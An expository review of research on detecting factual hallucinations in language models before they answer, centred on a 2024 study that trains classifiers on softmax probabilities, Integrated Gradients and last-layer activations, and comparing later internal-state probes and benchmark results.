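# Early detection of hallucinations in factual question answering from a language model's internal signals

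## What counts as a hallucination, and how a detector is scored

A large language model answers a question by continuing a text, and researchers call a false continuation a hallucination. Hallucination detection means identifying these false answers automatically, and early detection means predicting them before the model starts to write the answer. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested whether numbers computed inside a model at that point can predict a hallucination.

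Falcon-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, completed the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and went on to describe the city's students and multicultural atmosphere. It completed "Tsar Peter I was born in" with "1984" and added a degree in contemporary art history from a Croatian university. The two completions are much alike in grammar, tone and level of detail, so a reader has to know who Peter I was to spot the error. Errors about less famous people are harder to spot. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a model that named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. His mother was Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

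Models have improved a great deal since Falcon-7B came out in 2023, but they still get facts wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models' factual recall without tools. At the start of November 2026, the most accurate model on it, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 10%. The test's makers removed questions that models had mastered, so the error rate on everyday questions is presumably lower.

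### From question to answer

Falcon and the other models in the experiments are Transformers, the design behind most current language models. The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector by computing a weight for each earlier token and adding up their contributions in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. In "What is the capital of Germany?", the hidden state of the closing question mark at the last layer can contain a good deal of information from "capital" and "Germany".

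From the last token's final hidden state the model computes a score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\text{next token} = k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Snyder and colleagues chose each token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The system appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, until the model produces an end-of-text marker or the answer reaches 100 tokens.

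The first generation position is the point at which the model has read the whole question but has not yet produced a token. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the question and the model's weights already determine the entire answer at this position, and therefore whether it will be wrong. A small classifier may still be unable to predict this from the model's internal signals at that point, so the paper tests whether one can.

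Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, note that a system warned before the answer is written can decline to respond, fetch documents to help the model, or pass the question to another model. In each case it avoids generating an answer that it would have thrown away. A detector can also run while the model writes. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a system that scores the hidden states behind each new token before adding that token to the output. Most methods wait for the finished text. They may sample several answers and check whether these agree, or ask a second model to act as judge. Waiting gives a detector more information, and in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's comparisons the best late detectors did better on average than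 the best early ones.

### Which errors count

"Hallucination" covers several kinds of failure, which Zhang and colleagues sort by what the output conflicts with. One model, asked to summarise a note about a friend named Hill, wrote about Lucas instead, which conflicts with the input. Another began a passage on the NBA commissioner with Adam Silver, who holds the post, and ended it with his predecessor, Stern, so the text contradicted itself. The answer about Afonso II's mother conflicts with the facts.

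A checker can catch the "Lucas" error using only the note, but catching the error about Afonso II requires knowledge from outside the conversation. The 2024 paper studies this second kind of error. Snyder and colleagues asked closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents. They counted any factually incorrect answer as a hallucination, whatever the cause.

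Some researchers reject that definition. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the word only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. In their view, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The distinction matters for detection because the two cases may produce different internal signals. A model that has seen a popular misconception many times could well process it much as it processes a well-known truth, while a guess about an obscure person might leave traces of uncertainty. The 2024 paper's definition covers both cases, so its detectors had to find both.

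### Questions, models and labels

The questions came from two public datasets. T-REx is a collection of facts in the form of triplets, such as France, Paris and "capital of". Snyder and colleagues took three relations from it and turned each triplet into a question from a fixed template:

- Capitals: "What is the capital of England?"
- Founders: "Who founded Amazon?"
- Birth Place: "Where was Tsar Peter I born?"

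When a question had several answers in the data, they accepted any of them, so both Atlanta and Tbilisi count as the capital of Georgia. After removing duplicates, they used all 7,379 remaining Founders questions. They randomly drew 10,000 questions each for Capitals and Birth Place, which had more than 233,000 in the case of Birth Place. Another 10,000 came from TriviaQA, a set of general quiz questions ("Who won Super Bowl XX?") that usually lists several acceptable answers to each.

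They tested six models from three families on the questions: OpenLLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters), OPT (6.7 and 30 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). All are base models from 2022 and 2023. They predict text and have not had the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| | OpenLLaMA 7B | OpenLLaMA 13B | OPT 6.7B | OPT 30B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
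|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Capitals | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Founders | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Birth Place | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Falcon-40B has both the best and the worst figures in the table. According to the paper's text, it shows a clear lead on every task, but the Birth Place row contradicts this. Larger models did better on TriviaQA but not reliably elsewhere. For example, OpenLLaMA's larger version did worse than its smaller one on all three T-REx relations. The base rate, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, matters most for detection. For Falcon-40B, it ranges from 33% on TriviaQA to 94% on Birth Place.

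All of these figures depend on a rule for deciding that an answer is wrong. Models of this kind tend to produce more text than the question requires, so requiring an exact match with the reference answer would reject "Berlin, which is also its most populous city". Snyder and colleagues instead converted everything to lowercase and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. To check this rule, each of the three authors manually judged the same 100 TriviaQA answers from Falcon-40B. The rule's result matched their majority verdict in 98 cases.

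In one of the two failures, the rule marked a correct answer wrong. The question asked which of the Amazon queen Hippolyte's possessions Hercules had to produce, and the model wrote "The girdle of Hippolyte". The reference answer was "Magical Girdle", and the rule rejected the model's answer because it lacked the word "magical". In the other failure, the rule marked a response right although the model had only repeated the question, which asked which British Prime Minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton. The dataset accepted "Earl of Stockton" as well as "Harold Macmillan", so the repeated question contained an accepted answer.

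Agreement in 98 of 100 cases is good, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. The check also covers only TriviaQA, where the list of alternative answers lets the rule accept more responses. The paper reports no such check for T-REx. If the reference for a birthplace is a village and the model names the province around it, the rule records an error, but a human judge might accept the answer. Some of the 94% may therefore be an artefact of the labelling.

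Bang and colleagues point out that the containment rule also counts refusals as hallucinations, because an answer such as "I don't know" does not contain the reference answer. In their results on short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer 83% of the time and was correct 9% of the time. About 8% of its answers were therefore wrong, but the containment rule would have given a hallucination rate of 91%. The distortion is probably slight in the 2024 experiments, because their base models were not trained to decline, but anyone who reuses the method on a current assistant would have to handle refusals. Artificial Analysis does this by having a language model grade each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

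Miftakhova and Zaytsev object instead that one greedy answer is a poor guide to how risky a question is. Many systems choose among likely tokens at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly six times out of ten. Its risk of error is then 0.4, but a label based on a single answer can only be 0 or 1. They prefer to train detectors on the share of wrong answers among ten samples, although their test of correctness still accepts any answer that contains the reference. The objection matters little where the model will also run with greedy decoding, as it did in the 2024 experiments, but much more for a product that samples.

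### AUROC and accuracy

A detector gives each answer a risk score. The standard measure of the scores' quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a detector scores a model's three wrong answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and its two right answers at 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each outrank both right ones, so four pairs are ordered correctly. The wrong answer at 0.3 outranks only the right one at 0.2, which adds a fifth. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1.0. One that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and one that gives every answer the same score also gets 0.5, because each tied pair counts as half.

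Accuracy, the share of answers that a detector classifies correctly, is easier to understand but can badly mislead. Falcon-40B is wrong on 94% of the Birth Place questions, so a detector that always predicts an error has an accuracy of 0.94. Snyder and colleagues trained four classifiers for this model and dataset, one for each internal signal they studied. Their accuracies of 0.89, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 look excellent, but none is better than always predicting an error. On TriviaQA, the same model is right 67% of the time, so always predicting a correct answer scores 0.67. The trained classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

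For this reason the paper puts its accuracy figures in an appendix and bases its conclusions on AUROC, which separates the Birth Place classifiers much more sharply, with one at chance level (0.51) and the best at 0.81. Imbalance still makes an AUROC less certain, because the score depends on how the detector ranks the smaller class against the larger one. The test set is a random fifth of each dataset, about 2,000 questions for Birth Place, and Falcon-40B will have answered only about 120 of those correctly.

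A user also can't judge from a good AUROC how far to trust an individual warning. Suppose a detector's threshold is set so that it flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. In 100 Birth Place answers by Falcon-40B, it would flag about 66 wrong answers and 2 right ones, so nearly every alarm would be correct. In 100 TriviaQA answers by the same model, it would flag about 23 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so almost half the alarms would be false.

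## The four signals and how well they predict a wrong answer

Snyder and colleagues looked for signs that an answer would be wrong at three stages of the model's computation. One signal measures how much each word of the question influences the answer, two come from inside the last layer, and one is the set of probabilities for the answer's first token.

### Softmax probabilities

The hypothesis is that before a wrong answer the probability at the first generation position spreads over many tokens, because no single continuation stands out. Entropy measures this spread:

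$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

Snyder and colleagues illustrate the idea with two TriviaQA questions. Falcon-40B answered "Robert the Bruce" when asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, but the right answer is William Wallace. It correctly answered "Malta" when asked which Mediterranean island has the resort town of Sliema. The probabilities of the ten most likely first tokens peaked much more sharply for the Sliema question.

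The first token is an imperfect place to look for uncertainty about a fact, because a correct answer can begin in several ways, such as "Malta", "The island of Malta" or "It is on Malta". Each takes a share of the probability, so entropy rises even though every likely continuation is right. However, the classifier received the probabilities, not just their entropy, so it could also learn other patterns.

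### Integrated Gradients

When a model answers "Berlin" to the question about Germany's capital, the word "Germany" should account for most of that answer. Snyder and colleagues expected wrong answers to depend on many words of the question. Their two examples fit this expectation, with influence spread over the whole text of the William Wallace question but concentrated on "town" and "Mediterranean" in the Sliema question. They call these two words the important tokens, although the word that identifies the island is "Sliema".

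They measured influence with Integrated Gradients (IG), a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A simpler measure would be the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as an input changes. It fails where the output has levelled off. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 is what changed the output. IG adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

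$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

For the language models, $F$ is the probability of the first answer token and $x$ holds the vectors that the model looks up for the question's tokens. In the baseline, these vectors are all zero. Snyder and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps, within the range of 20 to 300 gradient computations that Sundararajan and colleagues give for the method.

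IG scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. IG gives a score to every number in a token's vector, but the classifier needed one score per token, so Snyder and colleagues took the L2 norm of the scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Two scores of 0.3 and −0.3 cancel out when added, but their L2 norm is about 0.42. The norm is never negative, so a word that made the answer token less likely can look the same as one that made it more likely. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores, and taking the norm does not preserve completeness. Snyder and colleagues chose the norm because earlier work had found that it performed at least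 as well as other ways of reducing the scores.

### Self-attention and fully-connected activations

The other two signals are self-attention scores, from the attention part of the last layer, and fully-connected activations, from the feed-forward part of the same layer. Snyder and colleagues recorded both at the last token of the question. They hypothesized only that the values differ in some way between right and wrong answers, and the classifier has to learn how.

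"Self-attention scores" almost certainly refers here to the vector that the attention part computes with the attention weights, although the term would normally mean the weights themselves. The notes to the released code, Amazon Science's *Identifying Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe collecting this signal with forward hooks, which usually record the output of a part of the network. The classifier also needs a fixed-length input, and the number of attention weights grows with the length of the question. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), which Zafar also co-wrote, uses the same two signals and refers to both as hidden states.

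### Training and cost

The number of IG scores varies with the length of the question, so for this signal Snyder and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one item at a time. It had four layers and 25% dropout, which randomly switches off a quarter of the units at each training step to limit overfitting. For each of the other signals, they used a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They trained these networks on a random 80% of each dataset, leaving the language model unchanged, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Training ran for 1,000 batches of 128 examples, or about 16 passes through the 8,000 training questions of the larger datasets.

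The signals differ greatly in how much computation they need. The model computes the softmax probabilities and the two last-layer vectors anyway, so a detector only has to save them and run a tiny network. IG needs 50 extra forward and backward passes through the model for a single output token. That is more computation than generating a short answer, which removes much of the benefit of an early warning.

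### Results by signal

The first four rows of the table give the average AUROC over the six models. The last two give the lowest and highest results for a single model and dataset.

| | IG | Softmax | Self-attention | Fully-connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Capitals | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Founders | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Birth Place | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
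| Lowest | 0.341 | 0.591 | 0.612 | 0.644 |
| Highest | 0.676 | 0.726 | 0.815 | 0.800 |

The two last-layer vectors, the fully-connected activations and self-attention, predict wrong answers best. Across the 24 combinations of six models and four datasets, the fully-connected activations score at least 0.70 in 23, self-attention in 16, and softmax in only two. Softmax is still clearly better than guessing, even on Birth Place, where the paper's text describes it as no better than random. Its lowest score there is 0.591, for OpenLLaMA-7B, while guessing would almost always score between 0.46 and 0.54.

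The paper reports its best result as "up to 0.80" in the abstract and as 0.82 in the introduction, where it refers to self-attention on Falcon-40B's Birth Place answers. The results table lists 0.815 for that case, which rounds to 0.82. The abstract's figure may be a cautious rounding or the best fully-connected result on a single dataset, 0.800. The highest value, 0.821, comes from a classifier trained on the four datasets pooled. These differences hardly matter, because the 0.815 is uncertain by about ±0.03, given how few of Falcon-40B's Birth Place answers are correct.

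A larger model's errors were not reliably easier to detect. The paper reports a consistent advantage for the larger OpenLLaMA, but detection from fully-connected activations scored higher for the smaller version on three of the four datasets. Detection has worked somewhat better on newer models. Datta and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on four Llama and Mistral assistants with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On English questions about capitals, classifiers using the fully-connected activations scored between 0.76 and 0.82, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 in the 2024 experiments. On two other T-REx relations, a place's country and its official language, they scored between 0.79 and 0.88.

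### The puzzling results for Integrated Gradients

Some of IG's scores are too low to be explained by chance, although Snyder and colleagues conclude that IG is slightly better than chance on TriviaQA and no better than chance elsewhere. On Capitals, the IG classifier had an AUROC of 0.341 for OPT-6.7B and 0.355 for OpenLLaMA-7B. With about 2,000 test questions, a detector that guessed would almost always score between 0.47 and 0.53. The classifier usually gave wrong answers lower risk scores than right ones, and reversing its ranking for OPT-6.7B would give an AUROC of 0.659, about as good as softmax.

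OpenLLaMA-7B's IG classifier has an accuracy of 0.70 on Capitals, where always predicting an error would score 0.56, yet its AUROC is only 0.355. A classifier could produce both figures only in a very contrived case. It seems more likely that the scoring contained a mistake or that the two figures come from different training runs. Reversed scores can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-30B reached an AUROC of 0.676 on the same dataset. This inconsistency makes the paper's negative verdict on IG less secure than it sounds.

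### Entropy, depth and combined signals

The results gave only weak support to the hypothesis that wrong answers come with high entropy. For Falcon-40B on TriviaQA, softmax entropy was higher for wrong answers, but the difference was much smaller for IG and the fully-connected activations, and absent for self-attention. Across the other models and datasets, softmax entropy was usually a little higher for wrong answers, but not consistently. On the three T-REx relations, IG entropy was on average lower for wrong answers, the opposite of the hypothesis. The classifiers for the last-layer vectors must therefore rely on patterns that entropy alone does not capture.

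How well the vectors predicted errors also depended on which layer they came from. When Snyder and colleagues tested Falcon-40B on TriviaQA, vectors from early layers did only slightly better than chance, and the results improved towards the last layer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared five depths in five newer models. The best depth varied with the model and dataset, but intermediate layers were consistently among the most informative. One possible reason for the difference is that Miftakhova and Zaytsev's detector uses the vectors of all the question's tokens, giving some more weight than others, while Snyder and colleagues used only the last token's vector. Information about "Germany" is present at that word's position from the start, but a last-token detector can use it only after the model has moved it to the end of the question.

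Snyder and colleagues trained a single classifier on all four signals for each of the three larger models, but it beat the best single signal in only one of twelve cases. That was OpenLLaMA-13B on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.751 against 0.722. On the same model's Birth Place answers, it scored 0.533, while self-attention alone reached 0.812. A classifier that ignored the other three signals would have matched self-attention, so the drop must come from the training and doesn't show that the signals duplicate one another. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the large number of inputs and the mixture of recurrent and ordinary layers made the combined network harder to train.

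### How early the warning comes

Snyder and colleagues found that their results held even when 96% of the responses started with the same newline character. This makes it unlikely that the classifiers worked only by detecting, from the vectors just before the first token, which word was coming. That could have worked if wrong answers tended to start with certain words. The other 4% of responses can't account for much. If a model is wrong a third of the time, a detector that recognised only those responses would have an AUROC of about 0.56, even if all of them were wrong. The vectors that precede the same newline must therefore differ between right and wrong answers. When a response starts with a newline, the warning also comes at least one step before the first word of the answer.

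The newline may also help explain why the other two signals do worse. When the first token is a newline, IG measures which words of the question led to the newline, which may have little to do with the fact being asked about. The softmax probabilities have a similar problem, because the newline takes up much of the probability and leaves less to distinguish possible answers.

Waiting for more of the answer did little to improve the predictions. In preliminary experiments, Snyder and colleagues tried averaging the signals over all generated tokens and using the last token, but neither helped meaningfully. Datta and colleagues also saw little change when they averaged over up to ten tokens.

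How much a detector gains by waiting for the answer probably depends on the kind of question. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results on Natural Questions, which has short-answer questions, the best detectors that waited for the answer beat the best early ones by only about half an AUROC point out of 100, averaged over five models. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, the average lead was 6.5 points and the largest was almost 14. When a question asks for a country's capital, the model has little to work out while it answers, so most of the evidence of an error is available before the first token.

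### Comparison with SelfCheckGPT

Snyder and colleagues also compared their classifiers with SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether several sampled answers agree and needs neither internal signals nor training. It assumes that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing than when it knows the answer. In their tests, it scored between 0.43 and 0.58, roughly the level of chance.

The test put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage because it used 20 samples per question at a temperature of only 0.1. Temperature divides the scores $z_k$ before the softmax, so a low value exaggerates the differences between tokens. A token that is half as likely as the top token at temperature 1 is about a thousand times less likely at 0.1. Most of the 20 samples were therefore probably nearly identical, whether right or wrong, which left the method little disagreement to measure. Falcon-7B was the only model tested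 at temperature 1. In the code notes, Amazon Science suggests that SelfCheckGPT did badly because the models are small and often produce poor text at nonzero temperatures. That could matter at temperature 1, but at 0.1 the text is almost the same as with greedy decoding, so the lack of variation is a better explanation.

Datta and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, with 20 samples at temperature 1 and better models. The internal signals still did better than both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. The advantage therefore seems real, though Datta and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may come from training on labelled answers.

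They also used a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares the samples by their word sequences (n-grams), as Snyder and colleagues did in one of their two versions. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, found that this version needs the most samples before its performance levels off. In the same paper, asking GPT-3 to check its own text against four samples worked better than a simple word-count version with 20. A stronger version might therefore narrow the gap, but would need more calls to a language model.

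Snyder and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their method. Their questions each call for a single fact, so one label of right or wrong fits the whole answer, but a biography may contain twenty claims of which three are false. The detector also needs access to the model's internal numbers. The model's developer and anyone running a model with downloadable weights have that access, but a customer who only receives text from a company's servers can't use the method.

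## Other detectors that read a model's internal states

Researchers had looked for signs of error in language models' internal states before Snyder and colleagues did, and many detectors have followed theirs. These detectors differ mainly in when they read the internal states and in what they are trained to predict.

### Two forerunners

Predicting errors from the question alone goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave a language model an extra output, P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer, and read it at the last token of the question. To get training targets, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and took the share that were correct. They then fine-tuned the whole model and the new output together. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA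 questions, where it counted as knowing an answer if more than half of its samples were correct. P(IK) also depended on what else was in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to judge whether a finished statement is true. To train this probe, called SAPLMA, they ran true and false statements through Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, which Snyder and colleagues also used. The probe takes the hidden state of the statement's last token (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, 2025) and passes it through three small layers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria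 and Mitchell trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning the facts of one topic.

The 2024 experiments resemble P(IK) in their timing and SAPLMA in leaving the model unchanged. SAPLMA's labels record whether a statement is true, which does not depend on the model that processes it, while Snyder and colleagues' labels record what one particular model is about to get wrong. A model might process "Peter I was born in Moscow" as true and still answer "1984" when asked where he was born.

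### Before the answer

*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts when a model will answer wrongly and then tries to prevent the error. Like Snyder and colleagues' best classifier, its classifier uses feed-forward outputs, but usually from a middle layer and averaged over all the question's tokens. On general, scientific and medical questions, it correctly predicted whether the answer would be right or wrong 66% to 77% of the time across six Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The researchers balanced the training data between right and wrong answers, and chance was 50%.

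For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, averaging the vectors over tokens gave an accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 71.0% for the last token's vector alone. When the researchers cut the last three tokens off the question, accuracy fell to 71.6% with averaging and 51.3% without it. A detector that uses only one position evidently depends heavily on which position it uses.

If the classifier gives a correct answer a probability of 0.3 or less, a second small network $g$ adjusts the hidden state $h$ of the question's last token before the model starts to write:

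$$\tilde{h} = h + g(h)$$

Alnuhait and colleagues trained $g$ to move $h$ towards the model's hidden state after reading the question followed by the correct answer. GPT-4o then compared outputs with and without the adjustment. The abstract reports that adjusted outputs were "34.4% more factual", but this is the average gap between how often GPT-4o preferred each version, so it does not mean that wrong answers fell by a third. The extra computation added about 3 seconds to a run of 400 prompts that took over four minutes. The version published in 2025 adds Qwen models and reports the same headline figures.

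Miftakhova and Zaytsev changed both what the probe predicts and how it combines the question's tokens. Their target, the share of wrong answers among $N = 10$ samples, is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j$$

Here $Z_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true risk is 0.4, this estimate is typically off by about 0.15, much less than a label of 0 or 1. The probe then computes its own estimate, $\hat{p}$, from the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of the question's tokens:

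$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q^\top h_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{q^\top h_k}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma\Big(w^\top \sum_{i} \alpha_i h_i + b\Big)$$

Training sets the vectors $q$ and $w$ and the number $b$. A token gets a large weight $\alpha_i$ if its hidden state points in a similar direction to $q$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The training loss is $-[\hat{y}\log\hat{p} + (1-\hat{y})\log(1-\hat{p})]$, which is smallest when $\hat{p}$ equals $\hat{y}$.

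The table shows the AUROC before the answer, averaged over five models with up to nine billion parameters. The linear probe gives every token the same weight.

| | Linear probe | Attention probe, one label per question | Attention probe, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from weighting the tokens, and the new target adds two or three points. In the HotpotQA row, the results with the old and new targets are identical to a hundredth of a percentage point for two of the five models. Two separately trained probes would hardly ever match so exactly, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

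The training target is also less new than Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest. They describe the 2022 work as judging a proposed answer, which is true of another method in that work. P(IK) needs only the question, and its targets already came from the share of sampled answers that were correct. The new probe takes much less compute to train because the language model stays fixed.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, change the input to the model instead. They add a few trainable vectors, usually about five, to those that represent the prompt's tokens, usually at the beginning, and train them together with a linear probe. The model's weights stay fixed, but the added vectors change its hidden states, and training can make errors easier to detect from those states. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, there are fewer than 25,000 numbers to train. Training still requires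 running the whole language model repeatedly, which took 85 minutes on one processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on a set of maths problems. The added vectors would presumably change the answer too, so the detector probably needs a separate pass over the question.

When applied after the answer, the method raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from an ordinary linear probe's 0.76 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Qwen3-32B. Mrykhin and Malykh then applied it at the first generation position without choosing new settings. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it still beat the linear probe that read the model after the whole answer. A better probe can therefore make up for reading the model earlier, at least when compared with a simple probe.

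### Predicting disagreement instead of errors

All of these detectors need someone to mark answers as right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training on semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread across meanings. For each training question, they sample ten answers at temperature 1 and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If all ten mean "Paris", the entropy is zero. If eight mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", it is 0.72 bits, and five groups of two give 2.32 bits. They then choose the entropy threshold that best splits the questions into low and high, and train a logistic regression to predict from a single hidden state whether a question's entropy is low or high. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling.

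The tests covered models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B and used hidden states both at the last token of the question and near the end of the answer. These states contained information about semantic entropy even before the model generated the first token of its answer. The semantic entropy probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained to predict correctness, but they did not perform as well as the full sampling methods, which require about ten times as much computation.

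Kossen and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be easier to extract than truth, because uncertainty is a property of the model while truth depends on the outside world. This is plausible, but predicting uncertainty instead of truth also limits the method. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the question is labeled safe for training.

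### While the model writes, and afterwards

A long answer needs more than a single score, so in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token as the model writes it. They trained a linear probe on a late layer to recognise made-up details such as names, dates and citations. Each detail gets the highest score among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

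The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which checked the details with web searches. These labels are noisy. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also trains small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct details, this version found 72% of the false ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but when errors fell meaningfully,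 about half of the correct answers were lost too. They consider that loss too large for practical use.

Other detectors use the attention weights themselves. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat these weights as links in a network of tokens and compute the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the network is connected. Tokens can only attend backwards, so all the entries above the matrix's diagonal are zero and the eigenvalues are simply the entries on it. With $T$ tokens, the eigenvalue for token $i$ is

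$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui} - a_{ii}$$

where $a_{ui}$ is the weight that token $u$ gives to token $i$. It is the average attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens, minus the attention it gives to itself. Suppose the second of three tokens gives itself a weight of 0.4 and receives 0.3 from the third. The average is 0.35, and the eigenvalue is −0.05.

The detector collects the largest eigenvalues from every attention head in every layer, compresses them and applies a logistic regression. On TriviaQA it had an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for Llama-3.2-3B. It uses the question and the answer together, so it works only after the model has finished answering. The models sampled these answers at temperature 1, and Binkowski and colleagues found that errors were easier to detect at higher temperatures. The detector might therefore do less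 well on the greedy answers that Snyder and colleagues studied.

### Comparison under one protocol

Each of these papers uses its own models, questions and rules for marking answers, so their figures do not show which detector is best. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers across 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct, and the researchers excluded those it marked as refusals. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors on the eight question-answering datasets.

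| Detector | Uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| PRISM | Hidden states with an added prompt | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| Semantic entropy probes | Hidden states | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Self-evaluation | Probability that the model calls its answer false | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
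| Perplexity | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
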